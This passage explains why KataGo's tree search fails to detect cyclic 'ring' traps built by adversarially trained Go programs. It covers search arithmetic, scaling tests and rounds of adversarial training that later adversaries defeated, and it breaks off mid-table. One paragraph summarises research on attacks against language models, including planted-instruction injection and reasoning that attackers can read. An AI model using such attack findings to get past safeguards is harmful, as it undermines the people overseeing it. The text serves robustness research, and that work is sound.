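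Early versions of MCTS evaluated a position by finishing the game with random moves, so evaluating the same position again could give a different result and add information. A network returns the same number every time. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that a neural network's estimates cannot be treated as entirely uncorrelated or unbiased, and that search algorithms work extremely well in practice while implicitly assuming they nearly are. This assumption is reasonable when a tree contains many different kinds of position, but it fails when the tree is full of positions that contain the same ring.

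An error that is the same for every move does no harm, because the search only compares moves. The network's error about the ring is harmful because it is larger for some moves than for others. Suppose KataGo has one last chance to save its ring, so that the saving move is worth +1 and a move elsewhere is worth −1, but the network rates both at about 0.98. It is almost right about the saving move but overrates the other by 1.98, so the search has no basis for preferring the saving move.

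A program's average error is a poor guide to failures of this kind. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested the same planner with 55 imperfect models of a small grid world, in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Two of the models had total errors within 1% of each other, yet the planner succeeded 97% of the time with one and 37% with the other. The first model's errors mostly concerned irrelevant details, while the second's affected the agent, the key and the door. Models that had learned from data also made systematic errors on rare but decisive events, which added little to their total error. Likewise, large rings are so rare in KataGo's self-play that misjudging them adds almost nothing to the average training loss, but an opponent can build one in every game.

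### How the policy head divides the visits

The search could still escape the bias by visiting the right moves. It chooses moves with the PUCT formula, which includes a bonus that depends on each move's prior, the probability that the policy head gives it.

When all moves have the same average value, only the bonus distinguishes them. Each visit then goes to the move with the largest $P(c)/(1+n(c))$, where $P(c)$ is the prior and $n(c)$ the number of visits the move already has. The visit lowers that move's ratio, and the next one goes to whichever move now has the largest. The ratios therefore stay nearly level at some common value $k$:

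$$\frac{P(c)}{1+n(c)} \approx k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 1+n(c) \approx \frac{P(c)}{k}$$

Adding up the right-hand equation over all $A$ legal moves gives $A+N$ on the left, where $N$ is the total number of visits. It gives $1/k$ on the right, because the priors add up to 1. Hence

$$1+n(c) \approx P(c)\,(N+A)$$

If three moves have priors of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, then 997 visits split into 899, 89 and 9. Each move's share is close to its prior and gets closer as $N$ grows. On a real board, most moves have tiny priors and receive no visits, but the same relation holds among the rest. Wu thought this property was important for training, because with some other formulas the search itself would distort the policy head that learns from it.

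The cyclic adversary creates nearly these conditions by giving up most of the board. Once KataGo's estimated chance of winning exceeds 99%, hardly any move by either side changes the estimate, so the priors determine where the visits go. KataGo's small bonus for a larger expected margin does distinguish between moves, but it probably makes matters worse because it favours moves that gain points, and filling the outside liberties of a ring seems to waste the adversary's turns.

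Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what happens when the values differ. They showed that the visit shares approximate the solution of an optimisation problem, which rewards moves with high values and penalises departures from the prior. The solution is

$$\text{share}(c) = \frac{\lambda\,P(c)}{\alpha - V(c)}, \qquad \lambda = c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{A+N}$$

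where $V(c)$ is the move's average value and $\alpha$ is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. The weight $\lambda$ of the prior falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a position with many visits responds to small differences in value, while one with few visits mostly follows the prior. Take a move with a prior of 0.01 that is better than the alternatives by 0.02. With KataGo's constant of 1.1, its share is about 2.3% at a thousand visits and about 98% at ten million. But even a search with ten million visits has only a few in each position several moves ahead, and these are the positions where it would have to find the capture.

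### Four unlikely moves

The network's estimate becomes correct again once the ring has been captured, and often a move or so earlier. A search that reaches such a position adds a correct estimate to its averages. Until then, every position it adds brings in the same error.

Search also depended on reaching the end of the game to correct the network's errors in competitive Pokémon. Tests of *PokaiTrainer* (2026), a program for Pokémon battles, compared its networks' estimates with proven bounds on 33 late-game positions. The worst network's estimates fell outside the bounds 79% of the time. A search with a modest budget put the value inside the bounds for every network tested, because the game was nearly over. Searches that looked only one step ahead inherited the error, and their mistakes correlated with the network's at between 0.40 and 0.86.

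The following numbers illustrate how hard it can be for KataGo to get that far, and are not measurements of its priors. Suppose KataGo has played elsewhere and its ring is now doomed. The adversary needs four more moves before the network's estimate drops, and KataGo replies three times in between. The policy head gives each of the adversary's four moves a prior of 0.01, since filling the liberties of a safe group would be pointless. Assume for now that KataGo's replies are always the expected ones, so that they take no visits away from the line. The position at the end, the refuting position, then receives a share of

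$$0.01^4 = 10^{-8}$$

of the visits. That is about 0.1 of ten million visits, which in practice means none, and about 10 of a billion.

| Prior of each of the four moves | Visits out of 4,096 | Visits out of 10 million | Visits out of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33 | 81,000 | 8.1 million |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.03 | 0.003 | 8 | 810 |
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.1 | 10 |

The table also shows that KataGo fails this badly only when its policy head and value head are both wrong. If the policy head gave the capturing moves reasonable priors, a search of a few thousand visits would find the capture even though the value head misjudged every position on the way. If only the priors were wrong, a single visit to the first of the four moves would reveal the danger. The two heads share most of the network, and the policy head learns from searches that rely on the value head, so they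 tend to be wrong about the same groups.

KataGo's replies make the refuting position harder to reach. If the visits split evenly among three plausible replies on each of KataGo's three turns, each refuting position gets a twenty-seventh of the figures above, or about 0.004 visits out of ten million and 0.4 out of a billion. KataGo may also threaten stones elsewhere, and when the adversary answers, the capture is two moves further away.

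The search does examine the move that would save the ring. Even with a prior of 0.01, that move would receive about 100,000 of ten million visits. But those visits return about the same value as visits to any other move, so its share stays at about 1%, and KataGo plays a move with more visits. KataGo would choose the saving move only if the search showed that the alternatives lose.

### One refutation is not enough

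Suppose the search does find the refuting move, and that the position just before it, with the adversary to play, has received 1,000 visits, 10 of them to that move. For the adversary, the refuting move is worth +1 and the others appear to be worth −0.98. The bonuses in the PUCT formula are only a few hundredths by now, so every further visit goes to the refuting move.

The averages still adjust slowly. After another 980 visits, the refuting move has half of all the visits to the position, and the position's average value is about zero. The move reaches 90% after about 7,900 more visits. The formula from Grill and colleagues would assign it 98% at once. They list this delay among the weaknesses of choosing moves by visit count, and they found that a program using the formula directly outperformed the original algorithm, especially with small searches.

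One step closer to the root, where KataGo chooses its reply, the search switches to other replies before the average reaches zero. If a reply has had 1,000 visits at 0.98, then 25 visits that end in a loss lower its average to 0.93. Other replies rated at 0.98 now look better, so the search visits them instead. These may lose in the same way, but the search has to find this out separately beneath each one, again through moves with low priors. The adversary's previous move still looks harmless, because its rating averages over KataGo's replies, most of which still appear to win. With ten plausible replies on each of three turns, the search may have to refute up to a thousand lines.

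A single argument lets a human player rule out every move elsewhere on the board. If a ring has fewer liberties than the stones inside it, any such move loses the race. Programs that solve Go problems exactly use a version of this argument. They identify a relevance zone, the part of the board on which a proof depends, and treat all moves outside it alike. KataGo's search has no such step, so it can generalize from one reply to another only through the network, which does not change during a game.

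### What KataGo's refinements do

KataGo's penalty for unvisited moves makes this problem worse. Without it, a move with a prior of 0.01 would get its first visit after about 100 visits to the position, if all moves looked equal. With it, the first visit comes after about 500. For a prior of 0.001, the penalty raises the number from about 1,000 to about 35,000, because the number of visits needed with the penalty is roughly proportional to $1/P^2$. Once a move has been visited, its own estimate replaces the penalised one, and it quickly catches up with its proportional share of visits. The penalty therefore only delays discoveries, but in the worked example it raises the number of visits needed to first reach a refuting position from about 100 million to about 500 million. If the visits also split three ways at each of KataGo's replies, the number is over 13 billion.

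Wu had noticed a related problem during training. Even a good move could receive a poor first estimate, which stopped the search from looking at it again. He therefore guaranteed each move from the root that had received a visit a minimum of

$$n_{\text{forced}}(c) = \sqrt{2\,P(c)\,N}$$

visits, and removed the excess before using the results to train the policy head. With a prior of 0.01 and 1,000 visits, the minimum is about 4. This helps the network discover unexpected moves for the player about to move, as does the random noise that KataGo adds to the priors at the root. Both apply only at the root, while the adversary's capturing moves lie deeper in the tree. In training games, KataGo also drops the penalty for unvisited moves when it adds this noise, and again only at the root.

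In later versions of KataGo, the network also predicts how far its estimate will differ from the search's estimates over the following moves, and the search gives less weight to positions where the predicted difference is large. This works well in ordinary tactical fights, where estimates swing from move to move. In games with a ring, the estimates stay near 99% for most of the game, so the predicted difference is probably small and the wrong estimates keep their full weight. Even if the network did predict a large difference because of the ring, it would do so in almost every position beneath a move, and multiplying all the weights by the same factor leaves the average unchanged. The weighting could even slow the correction, because the estimates change most just before the capture, where the search first finds evidence of the danger.

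Another refinement widens the search where the estimates beneath a position vary a lot. This doesn't help while the estimates all agree, but it should help once the search has found a first refutation. These conclusions are inferred from how the methods work. Measuring each method's effect against the cyclic attack would require an experiment that switches it off.

### Why search works in ordinary games

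Search still makes KataGo much stronger against ordinary opponents. Wang and colleagues found that its rating rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of visits. They estimated a gain of 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, or roughly 150 points for each doubling.

Ordinary errors are easier to correct because they usually don't persist along a line of play. In a chess example from *Search-contempt* (2025), a network rated a position at 0.004, about even, while a search rated it at −0.82, close to lost. One move later, the network's own estimate had dropped to −0.34. Searching one move deeper was enough to get a better estimate here, but on a ring the estimate may stay wrong for dozens of moves.

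Search can also correct severe errors in Go if only a few moves are relevant. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025), a program had to keep a Black group alive in a problem that involved letting White capture some stones and then capturing in return. The network was almost certain of the wrong result in some positions, and gave one of them a value of 0.99 for White. The search gradually corrected these values and solved the problem. The researchers suggest that such patterns may be too rare in the training data, which is also Wu's explanation for KataGo's errors on rings. But their solver had to prove a result in a confined problem, whereas KataGo has to consider the whole board and has no indication that the ring matters.

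Self-play is also likely to leave a trained network with errors that search handles badly. During the volunteer phase of its training, KataGo used 1,500 visits for its full searches, according to Wang and colleagues. When a search of that size corrected the network, the correction became a training target, and the network gradually learned it. When the search could not expose a misjudgment, the policy targets reinforced it. The value head does learn from the results of games, but if neither player attacks the ring, it survives and the result reinforces the error.

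Researchers can observe this feedback directly in games simple enough to solve exactly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) measured programs trained by self-play and search against perfect play in two domains. One was Chomp, in which players take turns breaking pieces off a chocolate bar with one poisoned square. The standard programs remained far from perfect. The paper argues that errors in the policy and value estimates pass into the search results and from there into later training. An additional training signal brought the network much closer to perfect play, which suggests that the usual signal from search had been limiting it.

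### What unlimited search would do

With unlimited visits, KataGo's search would find the correct move. The bonus for a neglected move grows with the square root of the visits to its position, so it eventually exceeds any penalty or difference in value, provided the move's prior is above zero. The search therefore keeps returning to every legal move. Since a superko rule makes Go a finite game, the search would eventually reach the ends of games, where the rules determine the result instead of the network's estimate. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) makes the corresponding argument for UCT, the standard form of MCTS before programs had policy heads, and shows that the search can take astronomically long to settle on the right move.

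Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, extended this result to the formula that AlphaZero and KataGo use. Their example is a chain of decisions. At each step, a player may either stop and collect a reward or continue, and the reward for stopping falls with every step. Only a player who continues to the end gets the maximum reward of 1. Because stopping early gives a higher reward than stopping late, the search spends most of its visits near the start.

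For a chain of $D$ steps where the search gives both options equal priors, the number of visits before it first reaches the end is at least

$$2^{\,2^{\,\lfloor D-1-2\log_2(cD)\rfloor}}$$

where $c$ is half the constant in the PUCT formula. With $D=20$ and $c=2$, this is $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. (The paper gives a figure above $10^{200}$, which appears to come from using natural logarithms where the formula has base 2.) Simply trying all the sequences in order would take about a million steps.

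A ring attack resembles this chain in that the line ending in the capture may look slightly worse than the alternatives until the last few moves, because the adversary gains no points by filling liberties. But KataGo's rating of its winning chances hardly changes along that line, whereas the rewards in the chain fall at every step, and a capture usually takes far fewer than 20 decisions. On the other hand, the moves in the chain have priors of one half. If KataGo's policy head gives a necessary move a prior of one in a million, the penalty for unvisited moves is enough by itself to delay the first visit to that move until the position before it has had about 33 billion visits.

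### Game-tree pathology

In the early 1980s, researchers found games in which searching deeper made a program's decisions worse. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) credits the discovery to Beal, Nau and Pearl, who studied minimax search, which gives each position the value of the best move for the side to play. Their artificial games assigned a win or a loss independently to every final position, so the values of neighbouring positions were largely unrelated.

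Nau and colleagues later identified three conditions that favour this pathology: many available moves, little similarity between the values of nearby positions, and an evaluation function with few distinct values. Only the first clearly applies to Go. Most moves change the value of a Go position very little, and KataGo's value head gives finely graded estimates. The pathology in the artificial games also arose because positions were too independent, whereas the estimates in a search tree below a position with a ring are all wrong in the same way.

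Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether MCTS can also get worse with more search. They generated games in which a player with a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and every other move loses it with a fixed probability, the critical rate. For each combination of settings, they searched 500 games with between 10 and 100,000 visits. When the critical rate was 1, so that only one move kept the win, UCT made worse decisions with more visits under every setting they tried. At a critical rate of 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

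They also proved that this can happen even when the evaluation of every position is perfect. If the search spreads its visits evenly, it averages over more and more distant positions, and the proportion of wins among those positions becomes nearly the same whichever move the player makes first. The proof requires an extremely high exploration constant, about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 visits, but the effect appeared at much lower values in the experiments.

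KataGo's failure involves the same averaging as these games, but it is not a case of pathology. In a pathological game, more search leads to worse decisions, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more. The proof also depends on a search that spreads its visits almost evenly, while KataGo's policy head concentrates them on a few moves. Finally, the critical rate around a ring is often well below 1 until the last moment, because there are usually several ways to save the ring.

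### Search traps

Work on search traps describes KataGo's situation better. In 2010 Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman studied chess positions where one careless move lets the opponent force a win within a few moves. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, the three researchers argued that UCT tends to misjudge such positions even though the proof of the loss is short. UCT concentrates its visits on lines that look promising and averages the results, so it can search some lines far deeper than the trap without establishing whether the forced win exists.

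When KataGo ignores a ring that needs defending, it falls into a trap of this kind. The adversary then has a forced win, often a short one, while the search examines other moves. The 2010 paper described such traps as unlikely in Go, and offered this as part of the reason MCTS had succeeded there while chess programs still relied on minimax. Such traps may be rare in ordinary games, but the adversary's strategy is to build one.

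UCT in 2010 had no neural network, and it had trouble with traps because of how it distributed and averaged its visits. KataGo has the same weakness, but its network usually compensates by giving high priors to the moves that matter, so traps become dangerous when the network fails as well.

Chess programs can find shallow traps by checking every sequence of moves to a fixed depth, but this remedy also doesn't carry over to Go. In the worked example, the capture takes seven moves, counting both players' moves. With 200 legal moves at each turn, there are about $10^{16}$ sequences. Even perfect pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the result, would leave about 1.6 billion positions to examine, more than a hundred times the largest search that Wang and colleagues gave KataGo.

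In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), the same three researchers argue that worst-case results like those for the chain do not explain why MCTS is strong in Go, where programs have only a limited number of visits. To study how UCT behaves when it works, they analysed short winning strategies planted in simple artificial trees. A ring attack falls between the worst case and the cases where UCT works. It is much easier to detect than the worst case, but training led KataGo's adversary to it from among the positions where the search does badly.

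## How much search it takes to see the trap

In the worked example of a doomed ring, ten million visits were too few for KataGo to reach the position that would have corrected its estimate. Wang and colleagues tested that level of search in real games between their strongest cyclic adversary, which used 600 visits per move, and the unpatched 2022 network. The adversary won 41 of 50 games (82%) when KataGo used one million visits per move, and 36 of 50 (72%) when it used ten million. In training, the adversary had never faced KataGo at more than 131,072 visits per move.

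Each match had only 50 games, so the 95% confidence intervals for the adversary's win rate are wide, at about 69% to 91% for one million visits and 58% to 84% for ten million. The five-game difference between the matches could easily be chance, but the decline from 97.3%, which the adversary scored in 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, is too large to be chance. More search therefore helps KataGo, but slowly, since it still lost most of its games at ten million visits, more than 2,400 times as many. An appendix to the paper gives the adversary's win rate at ten million visits as 76.7%, which probably comes from a different sample, because no number of wins out of 50 produces that figure.

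The matches had few games because each game takes so long. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, and KataGo makes about 150 moves in a 300-move game. ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as much search when it beat four professionals. To finish in a reasonable time, the researchers split KataGo's search among 10 parallel threads at one million visits and 1,024 at ten million, instead of their usual one.

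Using more threads makes a search faster but somewhat weaker, because each thread has to choose where to look before the others have finished. Tseng and colleagues cite KataGo's own benchmarks, which show a loss of about 2 Elo points per thread in searches of more than 5,000 visits. The loss per thread is probably smaller at ten million visits, where 1,024 simultaneous walks are only a ten-thousandth of the search. Still, KataGo might have lost somewhat fewer games with a single thread.

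The adversary could have played better. Kellin Pelrine studied the nine games it lost at one million visits. In five of them, it had trapped a ring and had a winning position, but then made a mistake that let KataGo escape. Its search had assumed that KataGo plays without search. The researchers returned to the last winning position in each of these five games and had the adversary use the recursive variant A-MCTS-R, which simulates KataGo's search. With 10 simulated visits, it found the right move in two of the five positions. It needed 100 visits for a third, 10,000 for a fourth and 100,000 for the last.

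Simulating 100 visits adds about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, which is few compared with KataGo's million. The adversary's win rate would have been 92% if it had gone on to win all five games, but nobody played those games to the end, and it might have made other mistakes later.

### Ten positions that KataGo had lost

The adversary's win rate may fall with more search for reasons other than KataGo seeing the danger. The adversary plans as if KataGo does not search, so it will mispredict KataGo's moves more often as KataGo searches more. An earlier version of the adversary lost some games to a searching KataGo when it planned this way, but won every game when it simulated KataGo's search. At very high visit counts, KataGo may also play differently from anything the adversary met in training.

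KataGo might also build fewer rings when it searches more. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so is unlikely to eat a poisonous one, even if they are bad at judging which ones are safe.

To test KataGo's judgment separately, Pelrine picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost, at 1,600 visits per move, to the same earlier version of the adversary, from 498 million training steps. Each position was the last one from which KataGo could still win if both sides played perfectly. The researchers gave KataGo more visits in the same position and recorded the move that its search ranked first. They counted a move as inconclusive if it only postponed the decision, usually by making a threat that the opponent had to answer.

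| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

With 500,000 visits, KataGo found the winning move in eight of the ten positions. That much search would take a few minutes per move on hardware that needs an hour for ten million visits. More search did not always help. In one position, KataGo found the winning move with 50,000 visits, switched to an inconclusive one with 100,000, and returned to the winning move with 250,000.

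Ten positions are a small sample. Even if Pelrine had drawn them at random, eight successes would be compatible with a true rate between 44% and 97%. He chose them by hand, looking for positions where the right and wrong moves were clearly distinct, because many others contain moves that only postpone the decision. Such moves delay the capture and so probably make a trap harder to see, so the ten positions may make search look more effective than it is. The test also did not account for the randomness in KataGo's search and in its choice of move.

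The test does answer the objection that search only makes KataGo avoid rings. In all ten positions the ring was already on the board, and KataGo could succeed only by finding the move that saved the game. KataGo also showed little sign of avoiding rings in the matches at one million visits. The adversary won 41 of those 50 games and had trapped a ring in five of the nine it lost. If it won the 41 in its usual way, KataGo built a ring in at least 46 of the 50 games. But search can find better moves without improving the network's evaluation of rings, since the network's weights are the same at every visit count.

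### How the adversary learned deeper traps

KataGo lost 82% of its games with a million visits, even though 500,000 were enough in eight of the ten positions. Those positions came from the earlier version of the adversary. The final version trained further, against opponents that search far more, and it sets traps that are harder to see.

Wang and colleagues compared the earlier and final adversaries by moves-to-capture, the number of moves between KataGo's last chance to save its ring and the ring's capture. They randomly chose 25 of the earlier adversary's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits and 25 of the final adversary's wins at ten million. They replaced one game that depended on a very complicated triple ko. For each game, they counted the moves in the quickest possible capture and added any delaying moves KataGo had played.

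The average rose from 6.36 moves (standard deviation 2.87) in the earlier games to 8.36 (standard deviation 2.69) in the later ones. A standard t-test gives $p = 0.014$, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.4 to 3.6 moves. The count includes both players' moves, so two extra moves mean roughly one more by each side. With the 1% prior of the worked example, the adversary's extra move means KataGo needs about a hundred times as many visits.

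Some of the difference may come from how the games were selected. The sample includes only the adversary's wins, and KataGo with ten million visits should escape the shallower traps more often. Wang and colleagues think this effect cannot be substantial, because the adversary still won about three quarters of its games, but it could matter more than they suggest. If trap depths follow a bell curve with the same spread as in the earlier games, and KataGo escaped exactly the shallowest quarter of the traps, selection alone would raise the average depth by about 1.2 moves.

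That is an extreme case, however. In five of the nine games that the adversary lost at one million visits, KataGo did not detect the trap, but the adversary failed to complete the attack. Most of the difference therefore probably reflects what the adversary learned. A qualitative reading of the games also supports this, since the positions at high visit counts were more complex and offered more plausible moves.

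The later games also had no very shallow traps. Six of the 25 earlier games had a distance of only three moves, while none of the later ones had fewer than five. The researchers tested KataGo on the six three-move positions. It found the winning move in none of them with 5,000 visits, in two with 50,000, in four with 250,000 and in five with 500,000. In the sixth, it failed with a million visits but succeeded with 2.5 million. With 200 legal moves there are 8 million sequences of three moves, so KataGo's search in that position was only a few times more efficient than trying every one.

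An attacker can deepen a ring trap because the number of moves between the mistake and the capture is not fixed. Pelrine contrasts this with the gift attack, a later attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. In that attack, the number of moves from the mistake to the loss is small and always the same. KataGo must also search that part of the board enough to favor the gift, but not enough to find the adversary's move after next. Tseng and colleagues found that the gift attack's success rate drops sharply once KataGo has more than about a thousand visits.

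### A billion visits

The researchers also tested how much search KataGo would need to see the final adversary's traps. They took five random games that KataGo had lost with one million visits per move, found the last position in each where it could still have won, and gave it a billion visits to choose a move. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five positions.

At ten million visits an hour, a single search of this size would take more than four days. Programs that play each other in tournaments typically use around a hundredth as many visits. Wang and colleagues conclude that more search alone is unlikely to remove the weakness without revolutionary progress in hardware.

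Five positions are too few to show that a billion visits never help. At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with a search that solves up to about half of all such positions. The researchers also used only games in which a million visits had already failed, which excluded positions that a moderate search can solve. This selection is mild, because KataGo lost most of its games at that level anyway. The result also agrees with the worked example, in which even a billion visits were too few.

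### Does the adversary win by searching more?

The original adversary won games against KataGo when the adversary used 600 visits per move and KataGo used ten million. KataGo was searching more than 16,000 times as much, so the adversary cannot have won those games by looking further ahead. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary also gained nothing by raising its own visits above 600.

The objection has more force against some later adversaries, which Tseng and colleagues trained against defended versions of KataGo. Three of these adversaries, using 600 visits, won more than 80% of their games against KataGo at 512 visits. Their win rates dropped sharply when KataGo searched more. The researchers therefore kept KataGo at 512 visits and reduced the adversaries' search. With 64 visits, an eighth of KataGo's, the three adversaries still won between 55% and 91%, and one did as well as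 it had with 600. With no search, they won between 13% and 29%.

These results suggest that much of the attack is stored in the adversary's network, and that its search mainly helps carry the attack out. Comparing visits also overstates the adversary's computation, because only about half of its 600 visits per move use KataGo's large network, and the rest use its own small one. That comes to roughly 300 large-network evaluations per move, fewer than KataGo makes with 512 visits.

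### Inference-compute robustness

Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how well a program can correct its mistakes when it gets more computing per move. Their measure, inference-compute robustness, is the rate at which the program's win rate against a given adversary rises as that computing increases. For a set of possible adversaries, it is the slowest such rate. They call this the most speculative of their three definitions of robustness. The other two are based on whether a program makes game-losing mistakes that a competent human would avoid, and on how much computing an attacker needs to train a winning adversary.

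The rate at which a program improves with more search can mislead on its own, because a program that already wins every game without search has no room to improve. The researchers therefore set a baseline by playing a program against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed and measuring how quickly the copy's win rate falls as the program searches more. If an adversary's win rate stays above the copy's, the program needs more search to beat that adversary than to beat the copy, so it lacks this kind of robustness.

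Elo ratings allow a rough version of this comparison for the original adversary. Winning 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits corresponds to a lead of 623 points. In ordinary games, each doubling of KataGo's visits is worth about 148 points, by Wang and colleagues' figures. An ordinary opponent with the same starting lead and a fixed search should therefore win a share of

$$p(N) = \frac{1}{1+10^{\,(148\,\log_2(N/4096)\;-\;623)/400}}$$

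when KataGo uses $N$ visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Cyclic adversary's win rate | Expected win rate of an ordinary opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% | 4% |
| 10 million | 72% | 0.25% |

The extra search gained KataGo about 460 rating points against the adversary, compared with an expected 1,660 against an ordinary opponent. The expected figure is a linear extrapolation far beyond the visit counts where anyone measured the gain, and each doubling of visits probably gains less at such high counts. But even if each doubling gained only half as much, the ordinary opponent would win about 23% of its games at ten million visits, far below the adversary's 72%.

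Tseng and colleagues apply their baseline to the networks that they or KataGo's developers had tried to defend, and conclude that none has strong inference-compute robustness. The strongest adversaries against each network stay above the baseline curve. The networks do fairly well by this measure against some weaker adversaries, including the gift attack, because a larger search overcomes the attack. Against these adversaries, the networks still fail the other two definitions of robustness, because the adversaries take little compute to train and win by exploiting mistakes that a human would not make.

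Language models can use more computing on an answer by reasoning for longer before giving it, and researchers have tested whether this protects them from attacks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that the success rates of many attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini fell, often towards zero, as the models reasoned for longer, even without special training against those attacks. Longer reasoning helped much less with harmful requests, because attackers could find wordings that the models' policy did not clearly forbid. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar gains in openly available models. One model's rate of ignoring planted instructions rose from about 35% to 75% as its reasoning grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, or word fragments. When the researchers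 checked the reasoning itself for signs of the attack, as they would if attackers could read it, longer reasoning made the models less robust, and another model's score fell from about 90% to below 20%. *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports that extra reasoning gave several leading models inconsistent protection against one kind of attack, or even weakened them, though it helped OpenAI's GPT models. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models that reason in internal vectors instead of text are generally easier to attack. The closest parallel to KataGo comes from *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which proposes that extra computing helps more when the components of an attack are closer to the model's training data, so it mainly benefits models that are already fairly robust. The rarity of large rings in KataGo's self-play fits this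 pattern.

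## Adversarial training and the attacks that got past it

More search did not protect the 2022 network from the cyclic adversary, so KataGo's developers tried to correct the network itself. They used adversarial training, which adds examples of an attack to a network's training data. Tseng and colleagues later tried a more intensive version on a copy of the 2022 network. Both times, KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against, but further adversary training produced one that could beat it again.

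### Training games that start with a ring

Rings are rare in self-play, so in December 2022 David Wu began setting up a small share of KataGo's training games from hand-picked positions based on the original cyclic adversary's play. KataGo plays both sides from there. If the ring is only a few moves from capture, an ordinary search can find the capturing moves. The policy head then learns those moves, and the value head learns that the ring's owner often loses.

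Tseng and colleagues report that these seeded games made up 0.08% of self-play at first. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of cyclic position. Wu already gave the higher figure in the early 2023 discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, so the share in the first months is uncertain.

Even this small amount of adversarial training defeated the original adversary, though the adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps. FAR AI's *Early adversarial training* gives results for the May 2023 network, which had trained on seeded games for five months. When this network played without search, the original adversary won 5.9% of 2,000 games. The adversary had won every game against the patched 2022 network when that network also played without search. When the May 2023 network searched, the adversary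 won none of 400 games.

### How further training revived the cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary by continuing its training from its existing weights, with the May 2023 network as the new victim. This took 1,155 GPU-days, about half the GPU time used to train the original adversary. The fine-tuned adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. With only 40 games at 100,000 visits, the true win rate there could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 33%.

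The adversary still won by capturing rings, but it now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. The network had evidently learned about rings like those in the seeded games, but not a reliable general rule. The seeded games did reduce the damage. The original adversary had won 97% of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, and 82% at a million.

Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, which had trained with seeded games for a year. The network has 18 blocks of a newer design and plays better than the older 40-block networks with the same computation per move. The researchers started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. They trained it first against an August 2023 KataGo network, then against newer ones over several months as KataGo's developers released them. They call the result the continuous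 adversary.

After 1,098 further GPU-days, the continuous adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the seeded games left fewer ways to beat KataGo, so an adversary had to repeat one that still worked.

Kellin Pelrine learned this attack too, but it took him more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* describes the winning game, in which he played Black. In earlier attempts he had built and surrounded the ring correctly, but KataGo had defended in time. This time he combined the attack on the ring with an ordinary fight over some stones at its tail. His move 277 threatened to cut off the tail and also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo let him capture the tail. It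 could still have saved the ring by capturing some of the stones inside it, and would have kept a considerable lead. Instead it played elsewhere, and Pelrine filled the liberty that decided the race.

Pelrine suspects that the last threat must not appear to endanger the ring. Capturing the tail was worth many points, so Black would have wanted the move even if he were not trying to capture the ring.

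Wu added positions from the continuous adversary's games to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. KataGo recovered faster than it had the first time, but the researchers needed little additional training to beat it again. They fine-tuned the May 2023 adversary for 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 network. The new version, which they call the big adversary, builds a larger, elongated ring. It won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

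The researchers stopped training the big adversary while it was still improving, because games against a victim with more visits took too much compute. It won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against that network. The continuous adversary won 27% after about four times as much fine-tuning. Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous adversary had happened on a narrow shape that was hard to improve. If so, its longer training is not evidence that the December 2023 network was harder to exploit.

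The big attack also seems easier for a person to carry out. Pelrine used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He aimed for a large ring and gave his surrounding groups many liberties so that they would take more moves to capture.

### The gift attack

To find out whether KataGo had weaknesses unrelated to rings, Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the December 2023 network, starting from the first version of the original adversary that could beat the 2022 network without search. That version had not yet discovered the cyclic attack. The new adversary learned to make KataGo give away two stones for nothing. It won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which they estimate this network becomes superhuman.

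The attack depends on a sequence that Go players call "sending two, returning one". Suppose KataGo is White and has one stone on the middle of three neighbouring points, next to a black group that is about to die. The other neighbours of the left point are black, and those of the right point are white.

| Stage | Left point | Middle point | Right point |
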